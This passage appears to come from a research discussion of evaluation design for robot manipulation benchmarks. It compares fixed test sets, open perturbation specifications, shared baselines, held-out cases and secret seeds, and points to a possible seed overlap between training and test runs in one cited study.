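A complete record makes a test repeatable, but whether every laboratory should run the same test is a separate question. With a fixed set of cases, all policies face the same planned changes, and researchers can compare a new policy with earlier ones without rerunning them.

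The main objection to a fixed test is that developers can train for it, as the path-obstacle results in LIBERO-Pro2.0 illustrate. A fixed test can also direct attention to the wrong problems. For example, a benchmark made up mostly of camera shifts is of little use for a warehouse robot that often drops parcels.

An open specification fixes a rule, such as "move the target by one standard deviation of its training positions just before the grasp," and leaves the details to each laboratory. This suits different robots and objects but makes the scores harder to compare. If a policy loses 20 points in one laboratory and 35 in another, the second laboratory may simply have used an object that is harder to grasp.

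Running a known baseline in each laboratory, as Norton and Flynn recommend, would help here. If the baseline policy also loses about 15 points more in the second laboratory, local conditions are a likely explanation. This requires extra trials, and comparing losses already takes many. Norton and Flynn also point out that a baseline is harder to share when it is hardware, such as a custom gripper, which each laboratory would have to buy or build.

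Held-out cases, which vary the test scenes without reusing training material, are a compromise between the two approaches. In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues provide 20 wordings of each task's instruction for training and 50 different ones for testing. The test wordings are deliberately harder, for instance calling bread "the baked item." New furniture textures come from a separate pool of 1,000 images for each class of object, and some tests use unfamiliar objects.

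But Li and colleagues have released the benchmark publicly. If the release includes the test pools, those pools stay held out only as long as developers choose not to train on them.

Holding out individual cases is a weaker test than holding out a whole kind of disturbance. Shin and colleagues trained part of their recovery method on 400 simulated failures, then tested it on separate episodes generated by the same procedure. This shows that the method works beyond the cases it learned from, but not that it can handle a new kind of disturbance. A benchmark could test that ability by, for example, letting developers train on moved objects and dropped grasps while reserving obstacles for the final test.

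Even when a paper tunes and tests on separate cases, it needs to list the seeds used at each stage so that readers can check for overlap. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tuned two thresholds on random seeds 500 to 800 and tested on seeds 0 to 400, which don't overlap. But they collected the reference runs for their failure detector from seeds 0 to 500. If the same seed produces the same starting scene, the detector may have learned from some of the test scenes. Any advantage may be small, because the reference runs contained no disturbances.

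A fixed subset, such as the 800 pairs from LIBERO-MAX, requires fewer runs than the full set, but developers can more easily tune a policy to a smaller public set. They could use the subset during development and save the remaining cases for a final evaluation.

For simulated tests, organizers could publish the program that generates the cases but keep the random seeds secret until developers have submitted their policies. All the policies in that round would then face the same new cases. Publishing the seeds afterwards would let others repeat the evaluation, and the next round could use new seeds. To compare results across rounds, the organizers would have to rerun a few older policies on the new cases.

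A shared service such as RoboChallenge could run physical tests in a similar way, keeping its perturbations private until the trials were over. This would make it harder to train for the test, but all the results would come from one service's robots and rooms, so other laboratories would still need to repeat some of the trials.
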